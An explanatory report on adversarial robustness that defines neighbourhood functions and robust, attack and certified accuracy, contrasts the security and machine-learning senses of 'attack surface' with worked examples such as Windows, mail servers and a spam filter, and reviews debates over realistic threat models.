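# Attack surfaces and neighbourhood functions in adversarial robustness

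## Adversarial examples and the set of allowed changes

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers study it most often in classifiers, which assign each input (a photograph, an email, a row of financial data) one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". No useful classifier can withstand every conceivable alteration, so a claim of robustness always refers to some set of permitted changes. A *neighbourhood function* specifies that set by assigning to each input everything that an attacker may submit in its place. Two studies that use different neighbourhood functions can report very different robustness for the same model. The related term *attack surface* comes from computer security, where it means the parts of a system that an attacker can use to act on the system, but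 some machine-learning papers use it for the permitted changes themselves.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) trace research on hostile inputs back more than two decades. Most of the present field grew out of one set of experiments on neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it return a wrong label of their choosing. If the image is a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, f is the classifier and l is the wrong label, they wanted the shortest vector r such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Finding r exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser.

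Szegedy and colleagues found almost invisible changes that made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich", although a person would still see the original subject in each. They named such altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

Random noise of similar size has no comparable effect. One of their small networks misread only 1.64% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly legible, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples too.

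Ordinary testing misses these failures because it samples inputs at random, whereas an attacker searches for the inputs that cause them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) quantify the difference in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

### Robust to what?

An adversarial example must be misclassified, and it must also be a permitted alteration of the original input. Alterations need a limit because an attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a panda with one of a bus, and "panda" would no longer be the right answer. Szegedy and colleagues required the change to be small, which suits photographs. Size matters less in malware detection. As Carlini and colleagues note, the altered program has to evade the detector while keeping its malicious behaviour,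 and it may differ from the original in many other ways.

To remedy this, they require every defence to state a *threat model*, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They also require attacks to stay within the limits stated in the claim. For example, a defence might claim to withstand changes of length up to 1.5, measured as straight-line distance between images (the l2 norm). A successful attack that changes no pixel by more than 0.1 (the l-infinity norm) but exceeds that length does not refute the claim, even if it shows that the claim is worth little in practice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim, with three parts that are all needed to check it: 90% accuracy, against l-infinity changes of at most 0.031,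 by an attacker with full access to the model.

### The neighbourhood function

The neighbourhood function supplies the part of the threat model that concerns the input. Let X be the set of all possible inputs. A neighbourhood function N assigns to each x in X a non-empty set N(x), the *neighbourhood* of x. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, describe the resulting contest step by step. Chance draws an input x and its correct label y from the population of examples. The attacker looks at both and picks some z from N(x). The classifier h receives z, without x, and must return y. Its loss ℓ is 0 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The *robust error* of h is the expected loss when the attacker always picks the worst member of the neighbourhood:

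robust error = E [ max over z in N(x) of ℓ(h(z), y) ]

The expectation E is over draws of x and y. The maximum is inside it because the attacker chooses z separately for each input. A single misclassified z in N(x) raises the loss for that input to 1, so *robust accuracy*, which is one minus robust error, is the share of inputs for which the classifier is right on the entire neighbourhood. The formula uses the same y for every z, so it assumes that no allowed change alters the correct answer.

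If N(x) = {x}, the attacker cannot change the input, and robust error equals ordinary error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) make the same observation, in different notation, in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. *Standard accuracy*, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right, is therefore robust accuracy against an attacker who can do nothing. Most definitions include x in N(x), since an attacker may leave an input alone. Under these definitions, robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy.

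Bhagoji and colleagues also use the neighbourhood function to compare attackers. If N1(x) lies inside N2(x) for every x, the attacker with N2 has every option that the attacker with N1 has, so it is at least as strong. The robust accuracy of any fixed classifier is therefore no higher against N2 than against N1. The usual way to produce nested neighbourhoods is to choose a distance d, let N(x) contain every z with d(x, z) ≤ β, and increase the budget β.

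In many pairs of neighbourhoods, neither contains the other. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of neighbourhood for records of people, with each feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first lets every feature change by at most ε, while the second lets a single sensitive feature, such as gender, take any value and keeps the rest fixed. If a record has gender coded 0 and age coded 0.40, and ε is 0.1, then the altered record (0.05, 0.45) belongs only to the first neighbourhood and (1, 0.40) only to the second.

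Neither attacker is stronger, and the ranking of two classifiers can depend on which attacker they face. A rule that uses only gender, with a threshold of 0.5, gives this record the same answer under every small change but a different answer when gender is flipped. A rule that ignores gender and uses an age threshold of 0.42 changes its answer under some small changes but not when gender is flipped. The two rules can be compared for robustness only after a neighbourhood has been chosen.

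### A classifier on a line

Four points on a line illustrate the definitions. A classifier puts every number below 1.5 in class A and every other number in class B. The test set consists of 0 and 1, which belong to A, and 2 and 4, which belong to B. The classifier labels all four correctly, so its standard accuracy is 100%. An attacker may then move each point by at most some radius in either direction.

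| Point | Correct class | Neighbourhood at radius 0.25 | Neighbourhood at radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 1 | A | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.25 to 1.75 (crosses 1.5) |
| 2 | B | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.25 to 2.75 (crosses 1.5) |
| 4 | B | 3.75 to 4.25 | 3.25 to 4.75 |

With the classifier and the data fixed, robust accuracy falls as the radius grows. At radius 0.25, every neighbourhood stays on the correct side of the threshold, so robust accuracy is 100%. At radius 0.75, the attacker can push 1 up past the threshold and 2 down past it, which lowers robust accuracy to 50%. At radius 2, only the neighbourhood of 4 stays on the correct side, so robust accuracy is 25%, and at radius 3 it is 0%.

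Another common measure of robustness, listed by Carlini and colleagues, is the average minimum distance the attacker must move a point to cause an error. Here the minimum distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, so the average is 1.25. The researcher doesn't have to choose a budget for this measure, but must still choose how to measure distance. The average can also mislead, since moving half the points in this example by just over 0.5 is enough to cause errors.

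### Attack accuracy and certified accuracy

Anyone can check a whole neighbourhood on a line by eye, but checking one is rarely possible for a neural network with thousands of input values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, and NP-hard for the usual distance-based sets even when the network has a single layer. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

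*Attack accuracy* is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after one particular attack. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack as a function a that maps each input x to a member a(x) of its neighbourhood N(x), usually by a heuristic search for a mistake. If the classifier is right on all of N(x), it is right on a(x), so attack accuracy cannot be lower than robust accuracy. It can easily be higher, because the search may miss an input that causes an error. In the example on the line, an attack that always moves points 0.75 to the right causes an error on 1 but not on 2, so attack accuracy is 75%, while robust accuracy is 50%.

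*Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the classifier has been proved correct on the whole neighbourhood. Every certified input also counts towards robust accuracy, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. It may be lower because most proof methods analyse a simpler set that contains every output the network could produce and some it could not. For example, suppose a verifier on the line uses rough arithmetic that widens each interval by 1 on both sides. At radius 0.75, it checks the range from −1.75 to 1.75 around the point 0. This range crosses the threshold, so the verifier gives no certificate, although the true neighbourhood is safe. It certifies only the point 4. The classifier's robust accuracy is 50%, and the bounds on it are then 25% from below and 75% from above.

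The gap between the bounds on a real network's robust accuracy depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network with certification in mind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Standard accuracy was 79.21%, attack accuracy 68.39% and certified accuracy 65.08%, so robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. A second network, trained only to resist attacks, scored higher on the first two measures, with 88.67% and 72.41%. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The second network may well be the more robust of the two, but its bounds are too far apart to show this.

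Published figures labelled "robust accuracy" are often accuracies under particular attacks. The RobustBench leaderboard, which Croce and colleagues set up to compare defended image classifiers, runs a fixed battery of four attacks called AutoAttack and reports the share of images still classified correctly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network for changes of up to 8 steps per colour value at 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 75.28%, and it may be lower, since many defences have looked strong until someone designed a better attack. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that one failed attack is no evidence of robustness, because the search may have been too weak.

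Certificates can be misread in a different way. A researcher knows that x is unaltered when it comes from a test set, but a deployed system doesn't know whether its input has been altered and can only certify the region around the input it receives. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, points out that an input which an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. The proof then guarantees that the system gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified region.

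### Adversarial training

Hanneke and Shaeiri consider *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from attacked inputs instead of clean ones, the most successful practical defence. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the goal as choosing the network's parameters to minimise the expected worst-case loss within the permitted set. For each training example x, an inner search looks for the most damaging input in N(x). In their version, the search takes repeated small steps that increase the loss and returns to the set whenever a step leaves it. An outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the input found, and the cycle repeats.

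The training therefore depends on the choice of N and does not guarantee robustness to changes outside N. Even inside N the guarantee is incomplete, because the search can miss the worst input. This is why the companion network of Melis and colleagues resisted attacks without obtaining certificates. The training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Across the CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel examined at 8 steps per colour value, this accuracy averaged 7.59 points below that of the same or a closely related architecture with ordinary training.

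### Other names for the neighbourhood function

Bhagoji and colleagues use the term "neighborhood function" and the letter N, but the literature has no settled vocabulary. Learning theorists mostly write U. Montasser and colleagues call U the "adversary", and Hanneke and Shaeiri call it a "perturbation map". It is a "perturbation type" in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and a "perturbation set" in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023). *Robust Online Learning* (2026) describes U(x) as the set of allowed perturbations. Reshef and colleagues write I(x) and call it a neighbourhood.

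Some papers start from a relation between pairs of inputs. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (2018) uses a "nearness relation" R, and *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2019) derives the neighbourhood from it, as all z with R(x, z) ≤ ε. Others specify a set of permitted differences, which Mądry and colleagues call S and Croce and colleagues call Δ. N(x) then contains every input made by adding one of these differences to x. This notation suits images, where one can add a difference to any picture, but it fits text badly, since the permitted replacements for a word depend on the word.

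Two of the names for the set of allowed changes also have wider meanings. Croce and colleagues say that the set Δ defines the "threat model", but Carlini and colleagues use that term to cover the attacker's goals and knowledge as well. Jones and colleagues, who study typing errors, write B(x) for the set of permitted misspellings of a sentence and call it the "attack surface".

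## What "attack surface" means in computer security and in machine learning

Jones and colleagues called a set of misspellings an "attack surface", a phrase that already had a different meaning in software security. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, found the phrase in a 1972 patent, where it refers to the tip of a drill. Michael Howard of Microsoft brought it into software security in 2003, in a magazine article about making Windows harder to attack.

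### Counting opportunities for attack

In 2003, people often judged a system's security by counting its known bugs or how often it appeared in public security warnings. Howard, Pincus and Wing objected to both measures in a workshop paper that year, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, because a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and a count of warnings ignores how a particular machine is set up.

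They proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack along three dimensions. *Targets and enablers* are the programs and data an attacker wants to control, and any others that help the attacker reach them. *Channels and protocols* are the connections into the system and the rules for using them. *Access rights* determine who may do what with each of these. For example, a web server is a possible target, the network socket it listens on is a channel, and an active guest account broadens access rights.

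To compare versions of Windows, Howard and colleagues used a list of 20 features that attackers were likely to exploit, 17 of them from Howard's article. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total. An open socket adds 1.0. An installed service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service that does both adds 2.1. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3 in its default configuration. Applying a security checklist, which meant disabling services, deleting unnecessary accounts and tightening permissions, lowered the score to 395.4. The same process lowered the score for Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. Removing opportunities for attack in this way is called *attack surface reduction*, and Howard and colleagues note that machines locked down like this escaped the Code Red worm.

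They also warn against reading much into the total, because it adds up different kinds of features. A system with ten open sockets and no web add-ons scores 10 on these features, and so does one with ten web add-ons and no open sockets, although the two are exposed to different attacks. Comparing Windows with Linux would also be a mistake, since both the list of features and the threat model would differ.

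### Entry points, exit points and weights

The list of 20 features came from experience with attacks on Windows, so it does not carry over to other software. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, replaced it with a general rule based on where data cross the boundary of a system. A *method*, meaning a named unit of a program's code, is an entry point if it receives data from outside and an exit point if it sends data out. It may do so directly or by way of another method. The attack surface then has three parts:

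- M, the set of entry and exit points;
- C, the set of channels;
- I, the set of untrusted data items, such as files that the system reads or writes and that an attacker might reach as well.

The rule excludes side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from, say, a program's running time.

Some of these resources are more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore weight each one by its *damage potential* d, the harm an attacker could do with it, divided by the *effort* e needed to obtain the access rights for using it. The measurement is a list of three sums:

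( Σ d(m)/e(m) over m in M, Σ d(c)/e(c) over c in C, Σ d(i)/e(i) over i in I )

A method's d depends on the privileges it runs with, and its e depends on who can call it. The researchers chose the numbers based on their knowledge of the software. A method that runs as root, the Unix account with unlimited rights, has d = 5. It contributes 5/1 = 5 if anyone can call it without logging in (e = 1), and 5/3 ≈ 1.67 if only logged-in users can (e = 3).

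### Measuring two mail servers

They tried the approach on Courier and Cyrus, two open-source programs for accessing email stored on a server. They searched the source code for methods that call standard input and output functions, and watched the running programs to find channels and files. All of Cyrus's methods run under a special account that can read every user's mail. They rated this account at 4, just below root.

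| Server | Method runs as | Who can call it | Entry and exit points | d/e | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | anyone | 56 | 5/1 | 280.00 |
| Courier | root | logged-in users | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | ordinary user | logged-in users | 142 | 3/3 | 142.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus account | anyone | 40 | 4/1 | 160.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus account | anonymous users | 35 | 4/1 | 140.00 |
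| Cyrus | cyrus account | logged-in users | 35 | 4/3 | 46.67 |
| Cyrus | cyrus account | administrators | 37 | 4/4 | 37.00 |

The contributions add up to 473.67 for Courier and 383.67 for Cyrus. The paper prints 522.00 for Courier, which does not match the sum of its terms, but Courier's total is larger with either figure. Cyrus scores higher on channels, with 3.25 to Courier's 2.25, because it opens an extra network channel through which users edit their mail filters. On files, Courier scores 72.13 and Cyrus 66.50.

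The researchers keep the three sums separate. They suggest that an administrator who worries about intruders gaining higher privileges should prefer Cyrus, and one who worries about open channels should prefer Courier. The sums are underestimates because the researchers had no tool that could find all the methods that receive or send data indirectly.

A ranking can depend on the chosen weights. The same team measured two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which have 107 and 109 entry and exit points respectively. They varied the gaps between successive privilege levels and between successive access levels. ProFTPD had the smaller surface with gaps of 2 and 17 (349.7 against 444.6), but Wu-FTPD had the smaller surface with gaps of 17 and 6 (1,672.1 against 1,785.3). Courier had a larger surface than Cyrus for almost every choice of gaps, because it has far more entry and exit points.

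### A loosely used term

Most writers who use the phrase "attack surface" do not say which meaning they intend. Theisen and colleagues examined 644 papers and other documents and found that 459 (71%) neither defined the phrase nor cited a definition. Another 86 cited a definition, and 48 gave their own. They judged the remaining 51 irrelevant after reading them in full, and excluding these raises the share with no definition to 77%.

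The reviewers sorted the 19 definitions that other papers had cited into six themes. Some definitions cover a system's methods, channels and data, as Manadhata's does. Others cover every way an adversary could do damage, the flows of data and control, or a list of exposed features such as open ports. The last two themes, the defences that keep attackers out and the vulnerabilities that users can reach, are further from the original idea. These differences matter in practice, because a program with no vulnerabilities has no attack surface if the term means reachable vulnerabilities, but Manadhata's definition still counts all its entry points. The reviewers treat the definition by Howard and colleagues as standard, but advise authors to state whichever definition they use.

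### Two uses in machine learning

The review's search ended in 2016, and the term has since become more ambiguous in machine learning. Some authors keep the security sense, in which the surface is the set of places where an attacker can act. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the phrase this way without defining it. It describes the many websites from which developers collect training data as a large potential attack surface. For example, an attacker might buy a web domain that a dataset draws on and replace the content there.

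An attacker of a machine-learning system may be able to change the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm or the inputs to the finished model. Some attackers can only send queries and read the answers. With generative models, an attacker may also control documents or web pages that the model reads while it is running.

Jones and colleagues instead use "attack surface" to mean a neighbourhood. This sense covers only one of the capabilities in the NIST list, control over the inputs to a finished model. A classifier could be right on every member of every neighbourhood and still fail if someone tampered with its parameters. In the rest of this report, "attack surface" has the security sense unless the text says otherwise.

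### An email filter

A spam filter shows how the two ideas fit together. Suppose that it reads four fields of each email: sender, subject, body and image. The attack surface, as far as the input is concerned, is the set of fields that the attacker controls. The neighbourhood function adds which values the attacker can put in them. Let x₁ to x₄ be the contents of the four fields in the starting point, the email before any alteration, and let Nⱼ(xⱼ) be the allowed values of field j. If field j is outside the surface, Nⱼ(xⱼ) contains only xⱼ. When the attacker can choose each field independently, the neighbourhood is the product of these sets, which contains every combination of allowed values:

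N(x) = N₁(x₁) × N₂(x₂) × N₃(x₃) × N₄(x₄)

Suppose the mail server verifies senders, so the attacker controls only the other three fields and can choose among 10 subjects, 1,000 bodies and 20 images. The neighbourhood contains 200,000 emails. If verification fails and the attacker can choose among three sender addresses, the surface grows from three fields to four and the neighbourhood triples to 600,000. A new entry point would add a term to Manadhata's measure, but it multiplies the number of possible inputs.

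With sender verification working, the filter's owner might strip images from all incoming mail or correct the spelling before the filter reads the text. The table shows the number of different values that can reach the filter.

| Field | No defence | Images stripped | Spelling corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Body | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Image | 20 | 1 | 20 |
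| Combinations | 200,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Stripping images from email removes a field from the attack surface. It works against every image, including kinds the owner never thought of, but it also removes honest senders' pictures. The server has to strip the images from the delivered mail too, because if the filter only ignores them, a spammer can put the whole advertisement in an image that the filter does not check.

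Spelling correction leaves all three fields open. The attacker can still send any of the 200,000 emails, but correction makes many of them identical before they reach the filter. If r is the corrector, the filter has to be right on r(N(x)), the set of corrected versions of the emails in N(x). This set is smaller in the example, but the benefit depends on the corrector, which leaves any misspelling it fails to recognise unchanged and may turn an unusual surname into a common word.

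The product formula fails when a limit applies to several fields together. If the subject and the body each have 10 alternatives besides the original, an attacker who can change both freely has 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. An attacker who can change at most one has 21: the original, 10 with a new subject and 10 with a new body. Specifying N then requires the joint limit as well as the list of controlled fields and their possible values.

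Damage can also rise while N stays the same. Suppose the company starts automatically paying any invoice that passes the filter. The attacker can send the same emails as before, and the filter makes the same mistakes, so its robust accuracy does not change. But a mistake that used to take a moment of an employee's attention can now cost the company money. Manadhata's measure does include damage potential. If a method that anyone can call starts running as root instead of as an ordinary user, its contribution rises from 3 to 5, although the set of entry points is unchanged.

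### Does a larger surface mean a less secure system?

In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) prove a theorem that supports this premise. If system A has all of system B's entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data items, and at least one more, then, other things being equal, every potential attack on B is also possible on A, along with others. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a "potential attack" is any sequence of actions in which data enter or leave the system, harmless or not, so more ways to interact with a system count as more potential attacks by definition.

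Neighbourhoods behave similarly, since adding members to N cannot raise the robust accuracy of a fixed classifier. Neither result helps to compare two sets when each contains something the other lacks. This is true of Courier and Cyrus, so the comparison between them depends on the weights.

Manadhata and colleagues show with their own example that weighted totals can mislead. A system with 1,000 entry points of weight 1 scores 1,000, while a system with a single entry point of weight 999 scores 999. The first has the larger measured surface but seems safer. They answer that the measure is meant for similar systems, in which such extremes should not arise. That is reasonable for two mail servers, but it rules out many comparisons that a software buyer might want to make.

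The empirical support is suggestive at best. In their mail server study, Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 experienced system administrators, of whom 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and 20% disagreed. They also analysed 202 cases from Microsoft's security bulletins. Severity ratings were higher where the vulnerable method had more privileges, and lower where the attacker needed greater access rights. But Microsoft bases those ratings on an attack's impact and difficulty, so they were likely to agree somewhat with a measure built from damage and effort. The researchers did not check whether systems with larger measured surfaces suffer more real attacks, leaving that to future work.

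Individual cases support reducing the attack surface more strongly than they support trusting the score. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that was open to everyone in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Windows Server 2003 restricted the interface to local administrators, and the worm did not affect it. Reducing the surface can thus protect against a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, which patching known bugs cannot do. But these cases are hand-picked successes, and the researchers call the evidence anecdotal.

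Reducing the attack surface also competes with the demand for new features. *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications* (Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, 2008) scored three successive releases of a service inside SAP's business software at 4,649.00, 4,687.00 and 5,298.44. For the third release, SAP's developers had restricted one public interface to other parts of the same platform. Under the paper's weights, this cuts the contribution of an entry point with damage potential 73 from 73 to about 4, but the release's new features still raised the total. The score does not measure how well the added code was written, and Manadhata and colleagues recommend both reducing the attack surface and improving the code, as separate ways to lower risk.

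In machine learning, adding an input field can make a system harder to fool. The result about larger neighbourhoods holds for a fixed classifier, but a filter that starts reading images is a new classifier with more evidence to use. An attacker who can alter only the text may find the new filter harder to deceive. According to Vassilev and colleagues, some studies found that combining images and text gives a model some resilience, while others found such models vulnerable when an attacker manipulates both kinds of input at once.

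Counting entry points also cannot distinguish a robust classifier from a fragile one. Two spam filters that read the same fields and run with the same privileges have the same measured surface, even if one withstands nearly every allowed change and the other almost none. They differ in the decision rules they have learned. Counting the members of N(x) does not measure robustness either, because a filter fails on x if it misclassifies even one member. A filter may correctly classify all 200,000 versions of one email but misclassify one of only two versions of another.

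## Deriving the allowed changes from what an attacker can do

The spam filter's neighbourhoods followed from a list of the fields a spammer controls. Researchers studying adversarial examples have often worked in the opposite order. They choose a convenient set of changes, usually all those below a certain size, and then name an attacker who might make them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that anyone who wants to improve security should start with a real system and a person who has a reason to attack it. That person's situation then determines the neighbourhood function.

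### Goal, knowledge, order of play and action space

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attack as a game whose rules have four parts. The attacker's *goal* may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The attacker's *knowledge* ranges from *white-box*, where they know the model's parameters and training data, to *black-box*, where they can only submit inputs and read the answers, perhaps a limited number of times.

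The *order of play* is whether the attacker or the defender commits first. If attackers must choose a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of the method's output and train on them. If the defender builds the model first, the model has to withstand attacks designed against it. Spam filtering is a repeated game in which both sides keep adapting.

The *action space* is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. It depends on both the neighbourhood function and where the starting point comes from. In the formula for robust error, the starting point x is drawn at random. This assumption fits a pirate who has to stream one particular match, but not a spammer who can write a new advertisement from scratch.

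### Five action spaces

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A version of a given input that no person can tell from the original | Given | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Any version of a given input that keeps its content | Given | Pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Free | Disguise worn past guards |
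| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Free | Image spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Free | Stolen phone |

A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, on a platform whose model compares streams with copyrighted originals. To evade the model, the pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. The viewers notice these changes, but they are on the pirate's side and put up with anything that still lets them follow the fight.

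In the disguise example, cameras at a site compare faces with a list of banned people, and guards watch for odd behaviour. A banned visitor can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. It doesn't have to resemble the visitor's own face, because the guards don't know what the banned people look like. Without guards, the attacker would be unconstrained. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition is also unconstrained, since the thief can hold up any object to the camera in private.

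Image spam hides an advertisement in a picture that the spammer designs from scratch. The picture has to deliver the advertisement, just as malware has to keep working, but it does not have to resemble any earlier email.

When the attacker can freely choose the starting point, N(x) no longer depends on x. For a spammer advertising a product, N(x) is the set of all emails that carry the advertisement, whichever spam email x is. If the filter lets even one of them through, its robust accuracy on spam is zero. All practical filters let some through, so robust accuracy cannot distinguish good filters from bad ones here. The time or money a spammer needs to find an email that gets through is a more useful measure.

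### The argument against small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used nearly the same rules, with a randomly drawn starting point and a limit on the norm of the change. Many of these papers presented their defences as a contribution to security. The argument against that presentation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A claim to improve security needs an action space that matches a plausible attacker.
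2. No known attacker has to make changes that are indistinguishable from the original.
3. A small norm is a poor stand-in for indistinguishability in any case.
4. Most of these defence papers therefore did not address a security problem.

Some researchers answer the demand for a plausible attacker by saying that security is only one reason to study small changes. Carlini and colleagues list two others: finding out how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and measuring how far machines are from human abilities. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, says that machine-learning experts usually know the difference between the two purposes named in its title, but that people in the media and in policy often miss it. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a recorded talk, gives the example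 of a classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole. Nobody has a reason to carry out that attack, but it shows how easily someone can make a model fail.

This answer does not conflict with the argument, because Gilmer and colleagues exempt research with other motives and ask authors to state their motive. Their conclusion is therefore about how researchers justified their experiments, and it leaves open whether the experiments were valuable.

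Gilmer and colleagues went through the examples in defence papers to support the claim that no attacker needs indistinguishable changes. The most common example was a stop sign subtly altered so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works against every model, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in storms, so designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

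Other examples had similar problems. A driver who wants to avoid speed-camera fines can cover the number plate with mud, which also defeats human reviewers. A forger who alters a cheque so that a cash machine misreads the amount can still be caught by the bank teller who checks it later. In some cases a less noticeable attack would last longer or be easier to deny, but the attacker could succeed without that advantage. Gilmer and colleagues did not find an example without such problems, but they allowed that one might exist.

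They object to norms because norms don't match how people see images. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. One change can also be glaring and another invisible even though both have the same l2 length. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to.

Mądry and colleagues had trained a classifier of handwritten digits to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only background pixels away from the strokes, which left every digit legible. A simpler attack, which drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Both attacks exceed the 0.3 limit in the original claim, but the classifier would be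 no use against an attacker who only has to preserve the content.

### Are small changes a necessary first step?

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based limits do not match real threats well, but defend them as a useful exercise because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *Position* likewise calls robustness within a norm ball necessary but insufficient, and adds that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

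The reasoning is sound for the pirated match. A change too small to see leaves the fight watchable, so the pirate's neighbourhood contains every small change, including any that cause the model to make an error. The reasoning is weaker for attackers who cannot produce every small change. A vandal with a spray can does not control the exact value of each pixel that a car's camera records, so a model might fail on some small changes that the vandal cannot produce.

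A first step should also lead to progress on the wider problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the norm-based test in 2014 meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would also work against other kinds of attack. But the best solutions involved training directly for the test, and they did not seem to work beyond it.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to misclassify an ordinary input. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a higher test error should count as a loss of security.

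Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in a separately marked passage. He thought that how easily an attacker could find and repeat an error mattered more than the total number of errors, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that may help security later.

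Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, developed the point about repetition. An attacker who can choose the starting point needs to find only one mistake and can then submit it indefinitely. If a model errs on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, finding a mistake takes 1/r attempts on average. Over m attempts, the error rate is then about

(m − 1/r) / m

If a model has an error rate of 2% and an attacker has 10,000 attempts, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it 9,950 times. Counting the first mistake, the error rate under attack is 99.51%. Keeping this rate to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of roughly 0.01%, which may be impossible for tasks where some inputs are ambiguous. Adversarial training does not help, since the attacker never alters an input. Goodfellow therefore disagreed with Gilmer and colleagues about the remedy and proposed models that keep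 changing after deployment, so that an input that caused a mistake once may not cause it again.

The usual measure of robustness is more informative when an attacker can make only a few attempts. An intruder at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each failed disguise, so they cannot try many. But someone who wants to get a fake photograph past a detector can upload hundreds from anonymous accounts and then spread the one that passes, so even a detector with 99% accuracy would offer little protection.

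### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. (An attacker with access to a model can use its gradients to work out how to adjust each pixel to increase the error.) The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

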